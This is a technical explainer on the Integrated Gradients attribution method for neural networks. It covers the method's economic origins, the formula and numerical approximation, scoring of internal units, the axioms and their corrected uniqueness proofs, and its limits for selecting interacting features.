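# Integrated Gradients: how it attributes a network's prediction to features, and how well its rankings select features for interaction analysis

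## What does Integrated Gradients measure, and where did it come from?

Integrated Gradients is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It gives each input feature a positive or negative number that represents how much the feature contributed to the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, three researchers at Google, published the standard account of it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, still counts it among the most popular methods of its kind. The mathematics behind it is older than deep learning and comes from economics, where economists used it to divide shared costs.

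### Features, scores and gradients

To attribute a prediction, we treat the network as a function F that takes a list of features and returns one number. The features are pixels in an image classifier, columns in a model of tabular data, and usually token embeddings in a language model, which are vectors that represent words or pieces of words. Features can also be inside the network, such as single neurons or the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal activity as a long list of mostly inactive units. F is then the computation from that layer to the output.

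Most classifiers return a number for each class, so the analyst has to pick one to explain. That number can be the class's probability or its logit, the raw score from which the network calculates the probability. Sundararajan and colleagues define the output F as a number between 0 and 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the logit.

The gradient of F is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the slope is the feature's coefficient, which makes attribution easy. If a model of bicycle rentals adds 50 rentals for each degree of temperature, then on a day four degrees warmer than a reference day, temperature accounts for 200 extra rentals. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) treats this product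 of coefficient and change as the natural definition of attribution for linear models. Attribution is harder when the model is not linear.

Deep networks are not linear, so the slope at the input can be badly misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that uses only the slope gives x no credit, even though x alone raised the output. This flattening is called saturation.

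Saturation is common in real networks. In a preprint a year earlier, *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) dimmed thirty photographs to black, then brightened each one step by step while recording the score of the top class. For most of the photographs, the score had levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness. In a photograph of a reflex camera, they found that most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the network's score for "reflex camera" slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997, so the classification did not need them.

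### Attributions, baselines and rankings

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring each feature's slope at more than one point. It accumulates these slopes along a straight line from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, to the actual input. The usual baseline is a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text. People assign blame by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause, and the 2017 paper justifies the baseline the same way.

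A feature's attribution is its share of the change in output between baseline and input. The shares add up to the whole change, F(x) − F(x'), a property known as completeness. In an example from the 2016 preprint, a language model given the words "the shareholders claimed more" assigns the next word, "than", a probability of 0.5307.

| Word | Integrated Gradients | Gradient at the input |
|---|---|---|
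| the | −0.1814 | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.1363 | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.1890 | 0.0054 |
| more | 0.6609 | −0.0009 |

The four attributions sum to 0.5322, which is close to the predicted probability; the small mismatch comes mostly from numerical approximation. The score for "more" means that as all the embeddings grew from zero to full size, the growth of the "more" embedding contributed about 0.66 to the change in the probability of "than". The plain gradient is tiny for every word and slightly negative for the word that matters most.

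These scores describe the network and do not directly describe the world. A large negative attribution for wind speed shows how a bike-rental model used wind speed on a given day. Whether calmer weather would bring out more cyclists is a causal question, and Sarpong and Commey warn that analysts can use attributions to answer such questions only under assumptions that few studies state and fewer meet. They also argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions. For Integrated Gradients, the obvious ones are the baseline and the path, and changing either can change the scores for the same prediction.

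The scores in the table are local, meaning they explain one prediction for one input. Global importance describes a feature's role over many inputs, and a common way to measure it is to average the absolute values of the local scores over a dataset. A feature that decides the prediction for only one patient in a thousand will have a low average, even though its local score for that patient may be high.

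Analysts often rank features by attribution and keep only the top k. Ranking the words above by absolute size with k = 2 keeps "more" and "claimed". At k = 3, the treatment of signs starts to matter. Ranking by absolute size adds "the", while ranking from most positive to most negative adds "shareholders".

### When features act together

Attribution is simplest when each feature contributes separately to the output, but features often interact. An interaction is the part of the output change that depends on features jointly, so no sum of one-feature effects can reproduce it. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the usual formal definition. A function contains an interaction among a set of features if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the set. For two features, this means that F(x₁,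 x₂) cannot be written as g(x₁) + h(x₂).

Two functions illustrate the difference, each with a baseline where both features are 0 and an input where both are 1. With F = 3x₁ + 2x₂, switching on x₁ alone raises the output by 3, switching on x₂ alone raises it by 2, and switching on both raises it by 5. The separate effects add up to the joint effect, so there is no interaction. With F = 3x₁x₂, switching on either feature alone does nothing, so the increase of 3 from switching on both is entirely due to interaction.

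Integrated Gradients still has to divide that 3 between the two features, and it gives each of them 1.5. It would give the same scores for F = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, which has no interaction, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two functions. Butler and colleagues make this point about bicycle rentals. If wind affects a model's prediction more on cold days, the contributions of wind and temperature become entangled, but the attributions don't show this. They also distinguish interaction from correlation, since wind and temperature may be correlated in the data without interacting in the model, or interact in the model without being correlated in the data.

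Neural networks are well suited to producing interactions between features. According to *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), interactions in ordinary feedforward networks arise at hidden units, which combine several inputs and apply a nonlinear function to the result, and later layers carry the effect to the output.

Some evidence suggests that the ambiguity matters in practice. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) studied eight real tabular datasets and labelled each feature by how it behaved in a given prediction, such as whether it acted alone, was amplified by other features, or was made redundant by them. Among pairs of features with nearly identical scores, between 45% and 57% received different labels. The scores came from SHAP, a different attribution method, but the ambiguity arises because any method that gives one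 number per feature has to include the interactions in those numbers somehow. In one of Oh's models, which predicts medical insurance costs, a single score for smoking combines a large effect of its own with an interaction effect that changes sign at a body-mass index of 30.

### From telephone bills to deep networks

In the early 1950s, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for fairly dividing a gain that several players produce together. Each player receives the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the players could join. In their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the rule to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter individually.

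The 1974 rule was first used to share costs slightly later, though people often describe it as a cost-sharing rule. *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), a survey chapter, traces that use to Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*. They considered how an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk should charge its many small users. The rates had to be fair and cover the full cost. In 1982 two pairs of researchers, Billera with Heath and Mirman with Tauman, restated the approach as a pricing rule for general cost functions, with axioms in purely economic terms.

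Roughly, the rule prices each service at its average marginal cost as everyone's demand grows from zero to its actual level, all in the same proportion. The marginal cost is how much an extra unit of the service would add to the total cost. For each service, a user pays the price times the amount used. Marginal costs are slopes, so Integrated Gradients does the same calculation, with features in place of services, the network's score in place of the total cost, and the baseline in place of zero demand.

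Demands can grow from zero to their final levels proportionally, one user at a time, or along some curve. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) proved directly that additive cost-sharing methods (those where the shares of two combined costs equal the sums of the separate shares) are all sums of methods that follow a path. The Google researchers later based much of their argument for path methods in general on this result.

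Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, extended cost sharing to explaining a change. They allowed any starting point, whereas cost sharing starts from zero, and they allowed functions that go down as well as up, so a share can be negative. Their main example is a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the product of the quantity, the price and the exchange rate. Suppose the quantity goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Spending then rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18 for quantity, 82.5 for price and 30 for the exchange rate, which add up to 130.5 rather than 86. Accumulating the slopes along the straight line from the old values to the new ones gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

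Sundararajan then applied the approach to neural networks with Taly and Yan. Their 2016 preprint already uses the name "integrated gradients" and acknowledges the link to Aumann and Shapley. Their 2017 paper focuses on the axioms because they had found it hard to judge attribution methods by experiment, since either the method or the network may be at fault when an explanation looks wrong. They applied the method to image, text and chemistry models. In one chemistry model, several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about the bonds between them.

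### The interactions left out

In their conclusion, Sundararajan and colleagues write that they "have not addressed the interactions between the input features" or the logic the network employs. The 2016 preprint gives the example of a molecule that might bind to a site only if it has both certain atoms and certain bonds between them, and states more bluntly that attributions "have no way to represent these interactions". It presents this as a limit of scoring individual features in general, which other attribution methods share.

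This is why researchers often add a second analysis that scores features in pairs or larger groups. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) presents one such analysis and illustrates the benefit with the sentence "this movie was not bad". The language model DistilBERT correctly classified the sentence as positive, and its pairwise scores showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", although "bad" is a negative word. A simpler network classified the sentence as negative, and its pairwise scores were mostly negative, including the one for "movie" and "bad".

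A five-word sentence has only ten pairs of words, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and even more larger groups. An obvious way to reduce the computation is to rank the features first and examine interactions only among those at the top. Oh does this with tabular data, keeping 12 features and therefore 66 pairs, but ranks them by a score that already reflects how strongly each feature interacts with all the others combined. Integrated Gradients was not designed to rank features for interaction analysis, but its scores take little compute and many analysts will have computed them anyway.

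Ranking features by their individual scores may select some interacting features for the second analysis but miss others. In the function 3x₁x₂, the interaction raises both features' scores, which would help them into the top k. But in an example from Janizek and colleagues, a network computes "exclusive or", so its output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. If the baseline has both features off, turning both on doesn't change the output, and Integrated Gradients gives each a score of zero. The ranking would put these two features last even though they interact strongly.

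## How is the attribution computed, step by step?

### The formula

Integrated Gradients scores a feature by multiplying two numbers. One is how far the feature moved from its baseline value. The other is the average slope of the output with respect to that feature, taken along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues write the score of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

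α is the fraction of the way from the baseline x' to the input x. At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, at α = 1 it receives the input, and at α = 0.5 every feature is halfway between its baseline and input values. ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at the point set by α. The integral adds up these slopes from α = 0 to α = 1, which gives their average because the interval has length 1.

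A feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input always scores zero, because the first factor is zero. Interactions affect the scores because all the features move together, so the slope for one feature depends on how far the others have moved.

The saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose slope at x = 2 is zero, illustrates both factors. Along the line from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the slope is 1 until x reaches 1 and 0 after that, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

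### How features share a product

The formula also determines how features share a joint effect. For F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), both features equal α at fraction α of the path from baseline to input. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages ½, so x₁ scores ½. The same reasoning gives x₂ the other ½.

For F = x₁²x₂, the split is uneven. The slope with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂, or 2α² on the line, which averages 2/3. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁², or α², which averages 1/3.

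Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) give the general rule in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*. They expand the function into a sum of terms, each a product of powers of the features' changes from baseline. Each feature in a term receives a share of it equal to the feature's exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, so a term with only one feature goes entirely to that feature. The term x₁x₂x₃², for instance, gives a quarter to x₁, a quarter to x₂ and half to x₃. The Shapley value would give each feature a third, because it ignores the exponents.

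The rule follows from the straight-line path. If the exponents in a term add up to K, the term's slope along the path is proportional to α^(K − 1), a factor that averages 1/K. Differentiating with respect to a feature multiplies the term by that feature's exponent, which gives the numerator.

It also explains why "exclusive or" gave both features zero attribution. When the features are 0 or 1, that function equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. When both features are 1, each receives 1 from its own term and −1 from its half of −2x₁x₂, for a total of 0.

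Networks built from ReLUs have kinks, so they have no exact expansion of this kind. Deng and colleagues suggest considering a smoothed version of the network instead. At a kink, the division can be less even than the rule implies. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the line between them, x₁ is smaller than x₂, so the slope with respect to x₂ is zero and x₁ receives the whole change, even though the function depends on both features jointly.

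### The algorithm

For most networks there is no practical way to solve the integral exactly, so software approximates it with a sum over m points on the line:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the logit of one class, and a baseline.
2. Create m inputs along the line, x' + (k/m)(x − x') for k = 1, 2, …, m.
3. Calculate the gradient of the chosen output at each of these inputs.
4. Average the m slopes for each feature.
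5. Multiply each average by the feature's change from baseline.
6. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x'). If the gap is too large, increase m and repeat.

A single backward pass, the operation that training uses to compute gradients, returns the slopes for all the features, so the number of passes depends on m and not on the number of features.

With m = 5, the saturation example looks like this:

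| Step | x | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The average slope is 0.4, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.8. The output rose by 1, so the check in step 6 gives a gap of 20%. The error comes from the third interval, between 0.8 and 1.2. The function rises in the first half of that interval and is flat in the second, but the sum uses only the slope at the right-hand end. With 25 steps the score is 0.96.

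The result also depends on where the points sit within their intervals. For x₁x₂, five right-hand endpoints give each feature 0.6, while five midpoints give exactly 0.5.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound on the error. Each interval contributes half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the interval's length. With m equal intervals, the bound on the total error is roughly proportional to 1/m. Putting more points where the gradient changes quickly should lower the bound, and the paper's algorithm chooses its points this way.

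*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap checked in step 6 equals the numerical error in the integral summed over all features. But errors in individual scores can cancel in that sum. For F = x₁² − x₂², again from (0, 0) to (1, 1), five right-hand endpoints give scores of 1.2 and −1.2. These add up to 0, the correct total, but the true scores are 1 and −1. An analyst who cares about individual scores or their order should also compare the results at m steps with those at 2m.

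Some methods avoid the gap. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a prediction among the layers of a transformer, credits each step with the change in output that occurred there, so the changes add up to the right total for any number of steps. This works because each layer has its own segment of the path. When many features change together along the same segment, each step's change in output must still be divided among them, and Integrated Gradients uses the gradient to do this.

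### How many steps are enough?

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the error within 5%. For a translation network they used 100 to 1,000, because the network was highly nonlinear. Papers from 2025 and 2026 use between 4 and 2,048 steps.

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) use the lowest number of steps in *GNN-VIEW*. Their interactive tool for explaining weather forecasts defaults to 4 steps to keep it fast. On the 50 predictions where their weather model made its largest errors, 4 steps recovered a median of 96% of the change in output. The gap sometimes exceeded 5%, so they recommend 8 steps for users with a graphics processor. The ranking seems to need less precision than the total. For a temperature forecast during Hurricane Laura in 2020, going from 4 steps to 64 swapped two of the most important inputs and left the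 rest of their ranking unchanged.

Other networks need many more steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error for an image transformer on pictures of pill bottles was 1.8% at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. For pictures of convertibles, it was still 1.1% at 512 steps. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, 64 steps were plenty.

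Large language models also need many steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compares nine step counts from 100 to 1,500. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, the error barely improved after about 500 steps. A Qwen model converged more slowly, and the experiments used 1,000 steps for it.

The number of steps can vary between calculations. *XU-RS* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, uses 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. The final calculation therefore takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if every reference input used 2,048 points. The actual reduction is smaller because the 73,216 figure excludes earlier runs and diagnostic checks.

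Researchers who score parts of a network sometimes use far fewer steps. *LIG* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients separately to each layer of the language model BERT, typically uses 32. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 to score neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. No number suits every network, so the total and the stability of the scores are better guides than a default.

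### Combining scores

Integrated Gradients gives a score to every number in the input, but analysts often want scores for larger units, such as tokens. A token embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which rarely mean anything to a reader individually. A token's score is usually the sum of its dimensions' scores. If a token had three dimensions with scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, its score would be 0.4.

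Summing preserves completeness, so the token scores still add up to F(x) − F(x'). This works for any grouping. Sundararajan and colleagues combine the colour channels of each pixel, and for one molecule they add up the scores of atom pairs. Pairs joined by a bond account for 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together for −3%.

Adding absolute values instead gives 0.8 in the three-dimensional example. This measures how much the dimensions contributed in either direction, but not whether the token raised or lowered the output. Lucatelli and colleagues rank 166 weather fields, such as the temperature at one altitude and time, by adding up each field's absolute scores over the map and dividing by the total for all fields. A field can therefore rank highly even if it raises the prediction in some places and lowers it in others.

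The same choice arises when analysts average scores over a dataset. Suppose three features have these scores on four inputs:

| Feature | Scores | Signed average | Absolute average | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 7 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

The root mean square is the square root of the average squared score, so it gives extra weight to large scores. Each column ranks a different feature first. The signed average ranks A first because A always pushes the output the same way, and ranks B last because B's scores cancel. The absolute average ranks B first. The root mean square ranks C first because C matters a great deal in only one case.

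All three are reasonable, depending on the purpose. Only signed averages preserve completeness. As Liu and colleagues note, they add up to the average change in output. Arora and colleagues use them to find neurons that consistently push a model towards the correct verb form. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) uses the root mean square to rank connections between the latents of two sparse autoencoders, one earlier in a language model and one later, treating each later latent as the output and the earlier latents as the features. The paper calls these connections interactions, but each score describes the effect of one latent on another, not a joint effect of two latents.

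### Scoring units inside the network

Neurons and latents have no baseline value of their own. Their values depend on the input, so there is more than one way to define the path for them.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced a version called conductance, which they describe as the flow of attribution through a hidden unit. It keeps the straight line in input space and uses the chain rule to separate out the part of each gradient that passes through the unit. For a unit with activation h, the part that comes from input feature i is

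(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

and the unit's total conductance is the sum over all input features.

Computing this directly requires the slope of every hidden unit with respect to every input. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) gives an equivalent method that takes much less computation. At each step along the line, the method multiplies the slope of the output with respect to the unit by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step. It then adds up the results.

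The alternative is to interpolate the activations. Arora and colleagues call this method IG-activations and trace it to Marks and colleagues (2025). It records the unit's activation on the baseline and on the actual input, then moves the activation in a straight line between those two values while the input stays fixed. In one of their tasks, the actual input is "The parents", the baseline is "The parent", and the output is the difference between the logits of "are" and "is".

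The two methods can disagree because a unit's activation rarely changes at a constant rate as the input moves. For example, a network might have one input x, which goes from 0 to 1, and two hidden units, h₁ = x and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1). The second unit stays at 0 until x reaches ½ and then rises to 1. The output is h₁h₂, which also rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score of h₁ | Score of h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
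| Conductance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Interpolating both activations together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Interpolating one activation at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG-inputs | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Conductance gives h₂ most of the credit because h₂ rises only late, when h₁ is already large. Interpolating both activations together ignores this timing and splits the credit for their product equally. Both methods satisfy completeness. Sarpong and Commey note that, in general, the endpoints fix the total and the path determines each feature's share.

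Interpolating one unit's activation at a time gives the same result as ablation, because it measures the whole change in output from changing that activation alone. Each unit then gets full credit for the product, so the total is too high.

IG-inputs, which Arora and colleagues attribute to Hanna and colleagues (2024), is similar to conductance. It averages the slope along the input path, then multiplies that average by the unit's total change. This is a fair approximation if the activation changes steadily, but here it leaves a quarter of the output change unaccounted for.

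The disagreement can be even larger because, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) points out, a unit's activation may rise and then fall as the input moves along its line. If the activation ends where it started, interpolating it gives a score of zero because its total change is zero. Conductance can still be nonzero if the output is more sensitive to the unit while its activation rises than while it falls.

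A unit can have low conductance even when substantial contributions pass through it. Liu and colleagues split conductance further, into the contributions of individual chains of units from input to output. In their digit classifier, one first-layer neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but had little net effect on the network's score for that digit. The 16,384 chains from the neuron to that score carried substantial positive and negative contributions, which largely cancelled.

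Arora and colleagues benchmarked some of these methods on Llama 3.1. Each method selects a small part of the network, and the score measures how closely that part reproduces the full model's behaviour. Lower scores are better, and random selection scores 0.74. Averaged over five tasks, a method based on IG-inputs scored 0.10 and one based on interpolating activations scored 0.16. Nearly all of the difference between these two came from two sets of exam-style questions. A simpler method that uses the gradient at a single point scored 0.08, so the extra steps brought no overall benefit on these tasks. The comparison did not include conductance, which Arora and colleagues consider arguably the most principled extension of Integrated Gradients to internal units.

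## Which axioms does it satisfy, and do they single it out?

An axiom here is a property that an attribution method should have for every function, input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues listed several axioms in 2017 and argued that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that satisfies them all. The method does satisfy them, apart from some complications where networks have kinks. The uniqueness claim is false as stated, but researchers have since proved corrected versions that add more axioms.

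### The axioms

Each axiom below comes with a simple case that a method must get right. In cases with two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1).

| Axiom | Requirement | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input differs from the baseline in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero score. | For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, x must not score 0. |
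| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that the function does not depend on scores zero. | For F = 3x₁, x₂ must score 0. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function have the same scores. | A network that computes 2x₁ and one that computes x₁ + x₁ must give x₁ the same score. |
| Completeness | The scores add up to F(x) − F(x'). | For F = 3x₁ + 2x₂, the scores must add up to 5. |
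| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. | If x₁ scores 2 in one model and 4 in another, it must score 3 in the average of the two models. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have the same baseline value and the same input value, they have the same score. | For F = x₁x₂, the two scores must be equal. |

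Most of these axioms follow from the formula. Implementation invariance holds because Integrated Gradients uses only the slopes of F, which depend on the function and not on how a network computes it. Linearity holds because the slopes of a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the slopes. Sensitivity (b) holds because a feature with no effect has a slope of zero everywhere. Symmetry holds because two interchangeable features that start and finish at the same values stay equal along a straight line, so their slopes match.

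### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the network's output at fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

g'(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x'). Integrating the right side one term at a time gives the Integrated Gradients scores. The two sides are equal, so the scores add up to the change in output.

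For this argument, Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that F is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of the true change of 1. Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by requiring a limit on how steeply the output can change and a slope at almost every point on the path itself.

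Common networks meet the condition on steepness but can violate the condition on the path. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, which includes every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients is undefined on that line.

Software still returns a score in such cases because it assigns some slope to every kink, but the score can depend on the implementation. For example, max(x₁, x₂) equals both ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. If the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, as is common, the first formula gives the whole change to x₂ and the second gives it to x₁. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, gives each feature half the change under either formula. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that when almost none of the line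 lies on kinks, the smoothed network's scores approach the original network's scores as the approximation improves.

Because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, it also satisfies sensitivity (a). If only one feature differs from the baseline, the others score zero because they have not changed, so that feature must receive all of F(x) − F(x'), which is nonzero if the outputs differ. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this reasoning does not work for every attribution method. A method that always gave the whole change in output to x₁ would satisfy completeness, but it would violate sensitivity (a) whenever a change in x₂ alone changed the output.

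### Methods that break an axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues treated sensitivity (a) and implementation invariance as fundamental and found that most earlier methods violated one of them. The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a) because of saturation. Their best-known criticism is that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance.

Both methods pass credit back from the network's output to its inputs, layer by layer. To avoid the saturation problem, they use a kind of average slope at each unit, roughly the change in the unit's output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. But average slopes do not combine across layers the way ordinary slopes do.

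The 2017 paper illustrates this with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

These compute the same function. If x₁ is below 1, both outputs are 0, and if x₁ is 1 or more, both equal ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1 and the scores for x₁ and x₂ are:

| Method | Scores in f | Scores in g |
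|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

The difference comes from the outer ReLU. In f, the ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its average slope is ½. In g, its input goes from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the version used here, converges to Integrated Gradients if the input changes in small enough increments.

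This matters because training can reach the same function through different parameter values, depending on the random starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for explanations to vary with those values. Their argument is about input features, though. Scores for internal units have to depend on the implementation, since f and g have different internal units.

### From axioms to paths

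The 2017 argument for uniqueness first narrows the options to path methods, then to the straight-line path, on the grounds that only this path preserves symmetry.

A path method accumulates slopes along some curve γ(t) from the baseline to the input. The score of feature i is

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × dγᵢ/dt dt

where dγᵢ/dt is how fast the feature is moving at that point. On a monotone path, each feature moves in one direction only and never doubles back.

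Sundararajan and colleagues relied on Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing to narrow the options. In Friedman's setting, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods, where the weights can depend on the users' demands but not on the cost function. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues restated this as a result about path methods and left out the averages, although they acknowledged a page later that averaging over several paths produces other methods that satisfy the axioms.

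The theorem also assumes that zero demand costs nothing, that extra demand never lowers the total cost, that the cost function is smooth, and that nobody pays a negative share. These assumptions make sense for costs, but neural networks don't fit them. A network's output can fall as an input increases, ReLUs create kinks, the baseline can be any input, and scores can be negative.

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the 2017 claim is false once negative scores are possible. Their counterexample uses F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first leg. Increasing x₁ raises it to 1 on the second, and decreasing x₂ returns it to 0 on the third, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores −1.

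This method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, but it can't be an average of monotone path methods. When both features are between 0 and 1, increasing either one never lowers x₁x₂, so a monotone path from (0, 0) can't give either feature a negative score.

Requiring sensitivity (a) as well does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, the path goes once around the box whose opposite corners are the baseline and the input, then takes the diagonal. A feature with the same value at both ends stays constant along this path, so sensitivity (a) holds. But for the function x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the scores are −2/3 and 5/3.

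Paths that double back are not just mathematical curiosities, since conductance follows one whenever a hidden unit's activation rises and then falls.

To exclude such paths, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. With this axiom, they recover Friedman's conclusion for smooth functions that can go up or down. They first shift and reflect the features so that the baseline is zero, then add a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. They apply Friedman's theorem to the sum and use linearity to subtract what they added.

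They extend the result to networks with ReLU and max units, as long as the paths spend almost no time at kinks. They leave open whether the original axioms, without the new one, allow methods that are not averages over any kind of path.

### From paths to the straight line

The second step of the 2017 argument is a theorem that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the idea with F = x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the path, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. Both areas are 1/2 on the diagonal, but they are 1/3 and 2/3 on the curve x₂ = x₁². There, x₂ gets more credit because it increases mostly when x₁ is already large.

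A path could also bend one way and then the other, making the two areas equal. The 2017 proof covers this case with a different function, which is flat except on a stretch of the path where one feature's value is larger than the other's. The function treats the two features identically, but the path gives them different scores. So if two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, a monotone path that preserves symmetry must keep them equal at every point.

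Lerma and Lucas found a gap in this argument. Symmetry preservation applies only to features that start at the same value and end at the same value. If one feature goes from 0 to 1 and another goes from 0 to 3, the axiom doesn't restrict how they move relative to each other. A method can therefore use a straight line when the features match and a curve when they don't, and still satisfy the axiom.

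Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example for two features between 0 and 1. If feature i changes by dᵢ in total, its value at time t is

x'ᵢ + dᵢ × t^(dᵢ²)

Features that change by the same amount move together along this path, so the method preserves symmetry. But for F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, ½), it gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.25.

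Lerma and Lucas describe their counterexample as artificial and would not abandon straight lines without some justification. But some practical methods with curved paths also preserve symmetry. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) includes a proof that its method, which adapts the path to reduce noise in the scores, preserves symmetry.

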